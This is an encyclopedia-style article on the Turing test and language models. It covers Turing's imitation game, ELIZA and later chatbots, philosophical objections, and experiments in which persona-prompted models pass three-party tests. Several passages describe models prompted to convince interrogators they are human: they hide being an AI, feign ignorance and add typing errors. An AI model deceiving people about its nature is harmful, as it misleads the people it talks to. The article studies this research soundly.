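# Turing-style tests as measures of human-like behaviour in language models

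## The imitation game and how it became a test of language models

A Turing test checks whether people can tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and then says which is human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and called it the "imitation game". He meant it to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague to be worth arguing over. For about seventy years, programs either failed the test or relied on narrow tricks to get through it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass the standard version if their instructions tell them what kind of person to play. Researchers now treat the test less as a test of intelligence and more as a measure of human-likeness, or how closely a machine's behaviour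 matches that of people.

### The game Turing described

The game is first played without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, sits in another. C knows the two only as X and Y and asks them questions to work out which is the man. They reply by teleprinter so that C can't hear their voices. The man tries to make C get it wrong. If C asks about the length of his hair, he might answer that it is shingled, a woman's cut of the time, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help C get it right, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can also say that she is the woman, but so can the man.

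Turing then supposed that a machine takes the man's place in the game. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when the game is played between a man and a woman.

Turing was a little unclear about whom the machine should imitate. On a literal reading, it has to pass for a woman while competing against a real woman. A few pages later, he restated the game with a man as player B. Most people who have run the test since have dropped gender and had the interrogator choose between a person and a machine that both claim to be human. Turing also described other versions. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, traces a restricted form of the test to Turing's earlier report "Intelligent Machinery". In that version, a weak chess player faces either another weak player or someone working through the moves of a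 written program, and may find it hard to tell which. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing described a version in which a jury questions the machine.

Typed answers hide the players' voices and also keep physical abilities out of the test. Turing wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual abilities, and saw no point in penalising a machine because it could not win a beauty contest. The interrogator may raise any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the player declines to write ("I never could write poetry"), a chess move, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the player answers the sum with 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error there. Later in the paper he explained that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes because perfect accuracy would unmask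 it, so even in the original design a good player sometimes has to perform below its ability.

This makes failure hard to interpret, as Turing recognised. A man who tried to pass for a computer would give himself away at once by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic, but this would not show that he could not think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose because it does it too differently from a person. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but he answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well.

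### The criterion and the prediction

By Turing's criterion, which compares the two games, the machine plays well if interrogators err as often with it as they do with the man. He separately predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would be able to make computers play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. He assumed the computers would have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes.

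People have often confused Turing's forecast with his criterion. The forecast gives interrogators a 70 per cent chance of being right and a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, so they would still identify the machine more often than not. Nothing in the passage makes 30 per cent a pass mark. The criterion does not strictly require a machine to fool interrogators half the time. If interrogators correctly identify the man in 60 per cent of games, a machine that they also identify in 60 per cent of games has matched him. Modern experimenters rarely run the man-and-woman game for comparison, so they use 50 per cent, the rate that guessing would give.

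### Roles, formats and scores

Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", a term still used today. In a three-party test, the interrogator questions two witnesses, one human and one machine, and decides which is human. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions a single witness and decides whether it is a person. Turing also mentioned this second form, and compared it to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has merely learnt it "parrot fashion".

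The three-party test is probably harder for a machine than the two-party test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, point out that it lets the interrogator compare the machine's answers with a real person's, while an interrogator with one witness can rely only on a general idea of how people write. The interrogator in a three-party test also knows that exactly one witness is a machine. In a two-party test, an interrogator who judges every witness to be human will pass every machine.

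A two-party score therefore means little without the score for real people. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a large public game, Human or Not, in which Jannai and colleagues had players chat briefly with either a language model or another player. Players judged correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, 73 per cent when the partner was human and 60 per cent when it was a bot. They took bots for human 40 per cent of the time and people for human 73 per cent of the time, so the bots were still far from doing as well as people. Yet the overall accuracy of 68 per cent falls just inside Turing's forecast and could be announced as a success on that measure, although the game was different from his.

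The usual score for three-party tests is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. If the machine wins 30 per cent of games, the interrogators' accuracy is 70 per cent, the figure in Turing's forecast. At a win rate of 50 per cent, the interrogators are doing no better than chance.

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, meaning that chance alone could plausibly account for any shortfall. Interrogators who click at random would give any program a win rate of about 50 per cent, so the researchers include a much weaker program in the same experiment. If interrogators reliably catch that one, they are evidently paying attention. Passing is also easier with few games, since a machine that wins only 8 out of 20 is not significantly below 50 per cent. A win rate significantly above 50 per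 cent is stronger evidence, because it means that interrogators systematically pick the machine over the real person as the human.

### How a language model comes to play a person

A language model is a program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it gives high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. To write a reply, the program selects a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. In a chat, the text begins with instructions, called the prompt, followed by all the messages so far. The prompt changes which words are likely. For example, a sentence that follows naturally from a description of a patient tax adviser would be odd coming from a bored teenager.

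Most people use these models as chat assistants, which have gone through further training. Developers use feedback on the model's answers to make it helpful, thorough and polite, and usually to make it say that it is an AI when someone asks. An assistant with these habits loses the imitation game as soon as the interrogator asks "are you a bot?" Even without that question, most assistants would give themselves away by answering "what's up" with a neat, well-informed paragraph. Jones and Bergen call admitting to being an AI a "trivial" reason to fail, and such a failure shows very little about what the model could do under other instructions.

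Experimenters therefore give the model a part to play. In their simplest prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules and some recent news, since a person would know what had happened last week but a model's training stops at a certain date. They also used a more detailed persona prompt, which describes the kind of person the model should play and how that person writes. Theirs described a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The software around the model also helps by delaying each message according to its length and the length of the message before it.

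In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests the need for such detail shows that the models can appear human but are perhaps less able to work out for themselves what that requires.

### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

Giving the machine a convenient character is much older than language models. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, between 1964 and 1966. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains in full how the program works. It scans a sentence for keywords, giving priority to those with a higher rank. A template attached to the keyword then splits the sentence into parts, and a second rule builds a reply from some of them. Given "It seems that you hate me", for example, the program finds "you" and "me" and puts the word between them into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If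 it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

ELIZA's best-known set of rules made it answer roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can hold a conversation while showing almost no knowledge of the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose, so the person typing supplies the knowledge and insight. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and that others wanted privacy while they confided in it. This tendency to credit a simple program with understanding or feeling is now called the ELIZA effect. It is a concern for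 every later result, because people's own assumptions may be the main reason a machine fools them.

In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a simulation of a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. PARRY was more complex than ELIZA and included a crude model of the patient's beliefs and a strategy for the conversation. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, reported that neither psychiatrists nor computer scientists could correctly tell its interviews from those of real patients. Although the judges were experts, they read finished transcripts and could not ask follow-up questions. A paranoid patient is also relatively easy to imitate, since evasive or hostile answers fit the character.

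Regular contests began with the Loebner Prize, funded by the businessman Hugh Loebner. Education Week's *You Be The Judge* (1993) gives the prize as $100,000, for a program that could fool a panel of judges into thinking it human. The first contest took place on 8 November 1991, and according to The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992), the highest score for human-like qualities went to PC Therapist, a program by Joseph Weintraub. It fooled five of the ten judges. The test was restricted in that judges had to keep to a single topic with each witness. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked Weintraub to suggest questions that would expose the program, and every question Weintraub suggested was against the rules. Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design ruled out any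 useful outcome. The organisers lifted the restriction in 1995. They continued to award smaller prizes every year, but no program had won the grand prize by the last contest in 2019.

By then another program, Eugene Goostman, had received more press coverage. Three programmers created it in St Petersburg in 2001 and gave it the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, said a boy of that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". The persona would also lead judges to excuse the program's shaky English. In June 2014, at an event at the Royal Society in London, 33 per cent of the 30 judges took the program for a human after short typed conversations. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, declared that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

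Warwick was treating Turing's forecast as a pass mark. By that standard, Goostman was not the first program to pass, since PC Therapist had reached 50 per cent in 1991 and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot had won 59 per cent of 1,334 votes at a festival in India in 2011. Simple questions could expose Goostman as a program. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4". Still, the persona worked as its makers intended, giving judges an innocent explanation for nearly every failure, at least in a five-minute conversation.

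### From intelligence to human-likeness

In 1950 intelligence seemed to be the hard part of passing for a person, which is presumably why Turing's sample questions are about poetry, sums and chess. Today's models write sonnets on request and calculate far better than most people, which can give them away in the game. Jones and Bergen found that GPT-4.5, when prompted to adopt a persona, was chosen over the real person in 73 per cent of its games. They suggest that the test is best seen as a test of human-likeness. Bergen told UC San Diego that it was originally a way to ask whether machines could rival human intelligence, but that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness".

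However, the test measures perceived human-likeness, which can differ from actual human-likeness. An interrogator can only compare a witness's answers with an expectation of how people and machines behave. At the 1991 Loebner contest, one judge took a human witness for a computer on the grounds that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. A machine can score above 50 per cent for the same reason, by matching the interrogator's expectations of a person better than the human witness does. Those expectations change as people get used to chatbots, so the same replies from the same machine could get a different verdict a few years later.

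## Arguments about what passing would show

Philosophers were arguing about what a pass would prove long before any machine could manage one. Turing himself never offered a proof that a machine which played his game well would be thinking. His readers, friendly and hostile, have often credited him with an argument anyway. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Interrogators in a Turing test could not tell the machine from a thinking person.
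2. If interrogators cannot tell them apart, the machine can converse as a thinking person would, whatever anyone asks it.
3. Anything that can converse like that can do, in words, everything that thinking allows a person to do.
4. Anything that can do all of that thinks.
5. So the machine thinks.

The conclusion follows if the four premises above it are true. Experiments can test premise 1. Critics have raised opposing objections to the other three, with some holding that people are far too easy to fool and others that no computer could ever pass.

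### What it proves if nobody spots the machine

Hayes and Ford (1995) pointed out in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that the imitation game is an experiment designed to find no difference, which psychology students learn early never to attempt. If an interrogator can't tell a machine from a person, there may be no difference, or the interrogator may have asked the wrong questions. The rules don't specify how thoroughly the interrogator must look.

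One example comes from Turing's original game, in which a man poses as a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tend to use more colour words than men, separating crimson from scarlet where a man would say red. An interrogator can test for this difference only if they know about it, and nobody knows how many other such signs there are. A player who passes today could therefore fail next year against an interrogator who knows more about linguistics.

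Jones and Bergen also tested a weaker program, ELIZA, which won only 23 per cent of its games. Their interrogators could therefore detect a large difference between a program and a person, but a better interrogator might still have found a subtler one.

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent shows that interrogators could tell the model from the people, but got the labels the wrong way round. Anyone who knew the result in advance could have reversed every verdict and been right in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen accept that, on a strict reading, a machine that beats people has failed to be indistinguishable from them. They reply that people differ from one another too. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might win regularly because of personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human.

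This is a fair defence of premise 1, but premise 2 also covers questions that the judge never asked. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that it was a mistake to involve a judge at all. Judges might reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style, or accept a mindless one because it was well made. ELIZA had already shown how easily people could be fooled. In his view, whether something thinks should not depend on "how gullible human interrogators tend to be".

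Block fixed this problem by defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whether or not anyone ever makes them. Premise 2 requires this capacity, but no test can establish it directly. Five minutes of chat is a small sample of what a person might say, and inferring the capacity from it is an ordinary generalisation that could be wrong.

### How far a conversation can reach

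*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) argues that conversation draws on so much of a person's experience that only something that had lived as people do could pass. This is almost the opposite of a natural objection to premise 3, that typed conversation leaves out most of what minds do, such as seeing and moving about.

His evidence was a class of questions he called subcognitive, whose answers depend on unconscious associations. For instance, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such effects in a group of people the day before the test, give both witnesses the same task, and judge the one whose results were closer to the group's average to be the human.

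An interrogator can use questions that look ordinary. French proposed asking for ratings from 0 to 10 of "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear. Most people find the cereal name awful and the bear's name sweet. "Flugly" reminds people of "snugly" and "cuddly", and the "ugly" in it does no harm in a toy's name. No dictionary lists these words, so the machine can't look them up. Other questions use only familiar words, such as how good dry leaves are as hiding places, or radios as musical instruments. French imagined asking for fifty to a hundred such ratings and comparing them with people's polled answers.

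Even a being's body affects how it answers questions. A being just like a person except for having eyes on its knees would have different associations with crawling, bicycles and long trousers, and enough questions would reveal them. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, repeated the prediction that no computer without human experience could pass a "rigorously administered" test.

In 2001 Turney claimed that a simple program could give human-like answers to subcognitive questions by searching 350 million web pages for words that occur together. A reply, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed even on simple subcognitive questions because it did not account for context or how the concepts were related.

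Language models get far more out of text than Turney's program did, and French's prediction looks much weaker than it used to. No chatbot has fallen off a bicycle or tasted a strawberry, two of his examples, but many people have written about these experiences. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to catch a model. They suggest that such experiences are easy to imitate because the training data is full of them. Still, the standard test that models have passed is much less rigorous than the one French had in mind. A five-minute chat leaves no room for his procedure of polling people beforehand and comparing dozens of ratings.

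French's other conclusion doesn't depend on the prediction. He accepted that a machine which passed would be intelligent, but he thought the test useless for studying intelligence in general. He imagined two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They agree to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and albatrosses all fail. The philosophers' test is for flying like a local seagull, and by the same reasoning Turing's is for thinking like a person from the interrogator's own culture. Premise 3 may well be true, but conversation also reveals much that has nothing to do with thinking.

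### Whether the right words are enough

Block supposed, for the sake of argument, that a machine could reply sensibly to anything, and then described one that could do this without any intelligence.

Block imagines a machine that keeps up a sensible typed conversation for an hour by looking up its replies. The number of possible conversations is finite, because a person can type only so many strings of letters in that time. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation in which one party's contributions make sense throughout, answering as Block's Aunt Bertha might to keep the character consistent. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence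 of one of them, and so on. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and guessed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A test of 100 sentences would then need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He didn't think this mattered, because the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity for sensible conversation is about a concept, and one conceivable counterexample refutes it. An opponent could add to the definition that the machine must manage without this explosion of storage and search, but the definition would then mention what happens inside the machine, which is what Block wanted to establish. *Behaviorism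 and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

Language models can't be lookup tables of this kind. The median conversation in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments had eight messages, about four from the interrogator. By Block's figures, storing a reply to every possible series of four questions would take about 10⁶⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A model with billions of internal numbers must compose its replies in a way that needs far less storage. Block's example doesn't show that this other way falls short of thinking. He accepted that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people had built it.

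The persona prompt complicates his argument. The model composes the replies, but Jones and Bergen invented the persona, a shy young person who uses slang, so they deserve some of the credit for the wins. They point out that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, went further than Block and argued that no program is sufficient for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols purely by shape. People outside send in a story and some questions about it. He follows the rules, as a computer does when it runs a program, and sends back symbols that, unknown to him, answer the questions. With good enough rules, the answers are as good as a native speaker's,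 so he could pass a Turing test in Chinese without understanding a word of it.

The usual answer is that the man is only part of what produces the replies, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the system can say that his head would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese without the other knowing it. Searle accused them of begging the question, since their only reason for believing that the second system understands Chinese is that it passes the test. But he may be begging the question too, since his evidence that nothing in the man understands Chinese is that the man isn't aware of understanding it, and the two sides disagree about whether that settles the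 matter.

Another reply is that people can judge whether anyone else understands Chinese only by their behaviour. Searle dismissed this because he was asking what understanding is, not how people detect it in each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates Searle's narrow conclusion, that a program may appear to understand without doing so, from his broader one, that human minds are not computational systems. The narrow conclusion is enough to refute premise 4.

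### A pass as evidence

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) wrote that the conventional wisdom among philosophers is that the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence. He was also drawn to the opposite view, that a machine that really passed would be very hard to dismiss, and he tried to reconcile the two.

One way to do that is to treat a pass as evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* traces this reading to Moor's *An analysis of the turing test* (1976). On this reading, success in the game supports the conclusion that a machine can imitate, or perhaps duplicate, what matters in a thinking person's brain. Premise 4 then becomes the much weaker claim that anything that converses like a thinker probably thinks, unless another explanation for its conversation is found. Block's lookup machine is not a counterexample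 to this version, because anyone who looked inside it would withdraw the verdict. Even Searle accepted something similar, writing that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to credit it with a mind for as long as nobody knew more about it.

*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects that Turing cared about the nature of intelligence as well as the evidence for it, and that Moor's reading reduces intelligence to whatever property passing the test indicates. This may be right about Turing, but people can still use the test as Moor does, as evidence of intelligence.

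How much the evidence is worth depends on how easily a machine could pass without thinking. In terms of probability:

odds of thinking after a pass = odds before × P(pass, if it thinks) ÷ P(pass, if it doesn't)

Suppose a thinking machine would pass nine times in ten. If an unthinking machine would pass once in a hundred tries, a pass raises the odds that a machine thinks by a factor of 90. If an unthinking machine would pass six times in ten, the factor is only 1.5.

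Before language models, it was hard to see how an unthinking machine could pass, so a large multiplier might have seemed reasonable. Such a machine might now pass by training on an enormous amount of human writing, although it's open to dispute whether a program could learn to continue that writing so well without doing something that deserves to be called thinking. Jones and Bergen's results are a reason to keep the multiplier low. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games without the persona prompt and 73 per cent with it. The prompt, which described a shy young person, presumably didn't make the model twice as intelligent, so the win rate must also depend on something other than intelligence.

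### Four things a pass could measure

A machine might pass the test because it is intelligent, because it behaves like people, because it matches what the interrogator thinks people are like, or because it is good at deceiving. These traits often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

Suppose an interrogator asks both witnesses for the capital of Burkina Faso. The machine could answer Ouagadougou from its training, but it is playing a bored nineteen-year-old and types "no idea lol". The human witness, who collects flags, names the city and adds a sentence about its history, and the interrogator decides that the human is the machine.

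The machine's answer, "no idea", displays no knowledge, although choosing to hide a fact may take some intelligence. Many real people word their answers this way, but most of them really don't know, so the resemblance is fairly superficial. The answer fits the interrogator's picture of a person perfectly, and it misleads the interrogator about both what the witness is and what it knows. The flag collector loses despite being human, knowledgeable and honest.

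Cases like this do happen. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who cited a witness's lack of knowledge as a sign of humanity were right more often than most, so a model with broad general knowledge has to feign ignorance to seem human. The flag collector resembles the witness in the Loebner contest who knew too much about Shakespeare, and Hayes and Ford report that long, well-written paragraphs counted against a human in that contest. They also mention a winning program that sometimes mistyped a word, backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. They called a program that must constantly think about the impression it is making "an artificial con artist".

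Researchers can measure actual similarity without an interrogator by comparing what machines and people do. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) used a survey of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science on whether science describes the world as it really is. They had a language model play each respondent and answer the same 30 items. On average, the model's answers differed from the human ones by a few per cent, but its philosophical positions were noticeably more coherent than people's. An interrogator chatting with one witness would be unlikely to notice this difference, because it shows up only across many respondents' answers. An interrogator who did notice the coherence might take it as a sign of a thoughtful person.

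### The interrogator's two pictures

In Jones and Bergen's account, the interrogator has two sets of expectations, one about people and one about AI. A witness can do well by matching the first or by defying the second. A simple way to write this down is to give each reply *r* a score:

score(*r*) = log P(*r*, if human) − log P(*r*, if AI)

The interrogator estimates both probabilities and judges the witness with the higher total to be human. Nobody does this calculation consciously, but the formula helps explain some strange results.

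How people really behave affects the result of a Turing test only so far as the interrogator has an accurate idea of it. GPT-4.5's success against real people is one example. Rathi, Bergen and Jones make a related point in *Judging the Judges* (2025): a Turing test evaluates the interrogator as well as the machine, because an interrogator who poorly understands either people or machines is easy to mislead.

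Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human 23 per cent of the time. Some may have been gullible or inattentive, but others chose it because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Its replies didn't seem especially human, but to these interrogators they seemed even less like those of a modern chatbot. They had a reasonable idea of how current AI behaves, but wrongly assumed that the program they were testing would behave the same way.

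Changing expectations alter the score too. Once people learn that chatbots can write in lower case and make typing errors, they come to expect those habits from an AI, and the habits no longer help a witness seem human. Hayes and Ford saw this happen with ELIZA. By the time of the Loebner competition, the first hint of ELIZA's manner was enough to identify a program as a machine. Arithmetic also seemed to be a distinctly intellectual talent until machines could do it, though that view changed more slowly. A win rate therefore depends on the machine, the people taking part and the date, so a lower rate in a later experiment need not mean that the machine got worse.

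Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks alone could not explain the models' success, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. It isn't clear that they're right. If interrogators give a lot of weight to slang and the human witnesses don't use any, such tricks could greatly improve a model's chances. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether people would have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. That comparison would show how much of the model's 73 per cent win rate is due to the persona rather than to the model's skill in playing it.

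### Defending, replacing or retiring the test

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, defends Turing by giving up the inference that his critics attack. Rapaport reads the test as a description of how people come to treat something as intelligent, not as a way of finding out what intelligence really is, and thinks the description matters more than the metaphysics. Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century "the use of words" and "general educated opinion" would both have changed enough for people to speak of thinking machines without expecting contradiction. Rapaport thinks the first change has happened, since ordinary people consult language models as they would a human expert, but that the second has not.

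Rapaport also denies that there is any such thing as *the* Turing test. The same model passes with an ordinary user, who has a friendly chat with it and compares it with other ordinary people, but fails with an expert, who probes it aggressively and compares it with an ideally intelligent person. The user and the expert can disagree without either being wrong, because they hold the model to different standards.

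This is a persuasive account of how people behave, and it fits well with Jones and Bergen's reading. But if a pass shows only that people take a machine to be intelligent, it does not show how the machine will perform on harder topics. Rapaport accepts this, and holds that whether a model passes is irrelevant to whether anyone should take its output at face value.

Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, wants to keep a behavioural test but remove the pretence. Pantsar reads Turing as mainly worried that people would refuse to recognise intelligence in a machine simply because it was a machine. A good test should also avoid finding intelligence where there is none, and a contest in impersonation is poorly suited to that. Pantsar would instead introduce an AI system into an existing community that interacts regularly on some platform, with nobody acting as an interrogator. The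 system passes if, after enough interactions, the members haven't identified it as a computer. Ideally, its developers should have been trying to create human-like intelligence, not to pass the test.

Pantsar's proposal removes the five-minute limit and the incentive to build systems that specialise in deceiving people. Some deception would remain, because the members presumably can't know that one of them is a machine, and somebody may eventually ask. An honest system would then fail simply by saying that it is a machine, as an unprompted chatbot does in the ordinary test. Pantsar leaves open whether passing would be enough to call the system intelligent.

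Others would rather drop the test. In 1995, Hayes and Ford wanted to move it "from the textbooks to the history books". They compared it to judging aircraft by their resemblance to birds. Engineers made progress with flight once they stopped copying feathers and flapping and worked on lift and control. The resulting aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch. Hayes and Ford likened disguising a computer's inhuman talents so that it can pass for a person to gluing a beak to an aeroplane. French (2012), in *Moving beyond the Turing Test*, likewise argued that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them.

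There was another call to retire the Turing test in October 2025, at a meeting at the Royal Society in London for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. Communications of the ACM reports that the participants agreed it was time, mainly because people are so easy to fool. Computing pioneer Alan Kay suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that Turing's needed a fairly short one. Computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, conceded that language models arguably pass, but called them "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the ELIZA effect. Sarah Dillon of Cambridge University said that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations.

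These arguments are good reasons to stop using the test as a measure of intelligence, but much weaker reasons to stop running it. If people are easy to fool, it is useful to know how easy, which machines fool them and whether they get better at noticing. Jones and Bergen value the test partly because it measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone realising. Hayes and Ford complained that the game "inevitably slides" from a concern with minds into a test of how well people can recognise other people. That is a fair description of what researchers now use it for.

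## Experiments in which people question a hidden partner by text

The strongest evidence that a language model can pass for a person comes from the three-party games that Jones and Bergen reported in 2026. Models did worse in the three years before that, partly because they were weaker and partly because experimenters were still learning how to instruct them. The earlier games also used different formats, and a score of 50 per cent doesn't mean the same thing in each.

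### Games with a single witness

The online game Human or Not was by far the largest test. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played the game in a month. Chats lasted two minutes and players had 20 seconds for each message, so they had little time for complicated questions. When two people were paired, each had to judge the other while also proving that they were human. The game included no weak program like ELIZA for comparison, so it's hard to say how much of the bots' 40 per cent success rate in passing as human came from players' carelessness.

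Jones and Bergen then ran a public game, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, in which one player asked all the questions and had five minutes to do so. They gave GPT-4 one of the prompts from Human or Not, and interrogators judged it human in 21 per cent of 43 games, about the same as ELIZA's 22 per cent. This suggests that the hurried, distracted players of Human or Not had been too ready to judge bots human, although those bots also used other models and prompts.

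GPT-4's success at passing as human depended heavily on its prompt, ranging from 6 to 49.7 per cent of games. The lowest figure is unreliable because it represents one success in 18 games, but two prompts tested in hundreds of games each also differed widely, at 31 and 49.7 per cent. The most successful prompt described a young, sassy person who types in lower case, is bad at maths and isn't really trying to convince anybody. In three small comparisons, asking the model for more spelling and grammar mistakes raised its success rate each time. Interrogators were also suspicious of real people, judging them to be human in only 66 per cent of games.

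*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 500 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants for online studies. Each person played one game, randomly assigned either to be a witness or to question one kind of witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent.

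GPT-3.5's score of 50 per cent is odd, because in the public game it never scored above 20 per cent with any prompt, and with an earlier version of the same persona it scored only 14 per cent, in 28 games. The model had since been updated and the prompt had changed slightly, but the interrogators were also different. People who seek out a Turing test for fun are probably harder to fool than paid workers who play once.

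Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing because it was judged human 54 per cent of the time, which was not significantly below 50. That threshold is questionable when the interrogator questions only one witness. If half the witnesses are people and half are GPT-4, an interrogator with these success rates is right about 67 per cent of the people and 46 per cent of the machines, or 56.5 per cent overall, which is only slightly better than guessing. The gap between GPT-4 and real people was statistically significant, and a machine that behaved exactly as people do would have been judged human 67 per cent of the time.

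In a three-party game, the interrogator judges either the machine or the person to be the human, so their win rates add up to 100 per cent and can be equal only at 50. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, accepts both two-party and three-party games as valid tests but applies the 50 per cent threshold only to the three-party game.

### Older models with a human rival

Older models did very badly when interrogators could compare them with a person. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) ran 37 three-party games with GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit. Interrogators identified the computer in 36 of the 37 games, or 97 per cent. Allowing for the small number of games, the model's true win rate was probably no higher than about 14 per cent.

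Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game for comparison, which almost nobody else has done. In 37 games between a man posing as a woman and a real woman, interrogators identified the man only 16 times, or 43 per cent. By Turing's criterion, GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed by a wide margin. Because the result for the men was statistically indistinguishable from chance, Temtsin and colleagues concluded that experimenters could use 50 per cent as the benchmark instead of running the second game.

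The prompt may have contributed to the failure. It included instructions to answer in up to two sentences, using formal language with frequent grammatical errors, which is a strange way for a student to chat. It also included an instruction to pause before answering, as though thinking and typing, but only the software around a model can add that pause.

In a smaller trial of ChatGPT-4, interrogators identified the machine in nine of ten games. Interrogators who guessed would do at least that well only about 1 per cent of the time, so the trial is reasonable evidence that the model's true win rate is below 50 per cent. It is poor evidence of how far below, because a machine with a true win rate of 30 per cent would still win at most one of its ten games about 15 per cent of the time. Giunti argues that such limited data does not fully justify the verdict that ChatGPT-4 fails the test.

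### The experiment that models passed

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 Prolific workers. They preregistered their hypotheses. Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as interrogator and four as human witness, and did not learn after each round whether the verdict was right.

Interrogators saw the two conversations side by side on a split screen and opened each with a message of up to 300 characters. Players could send only one message at a time, and the witnesses couldn't see each other's answers. After five minutes, or earlier if they had decided, interrogators said which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The final data covered 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

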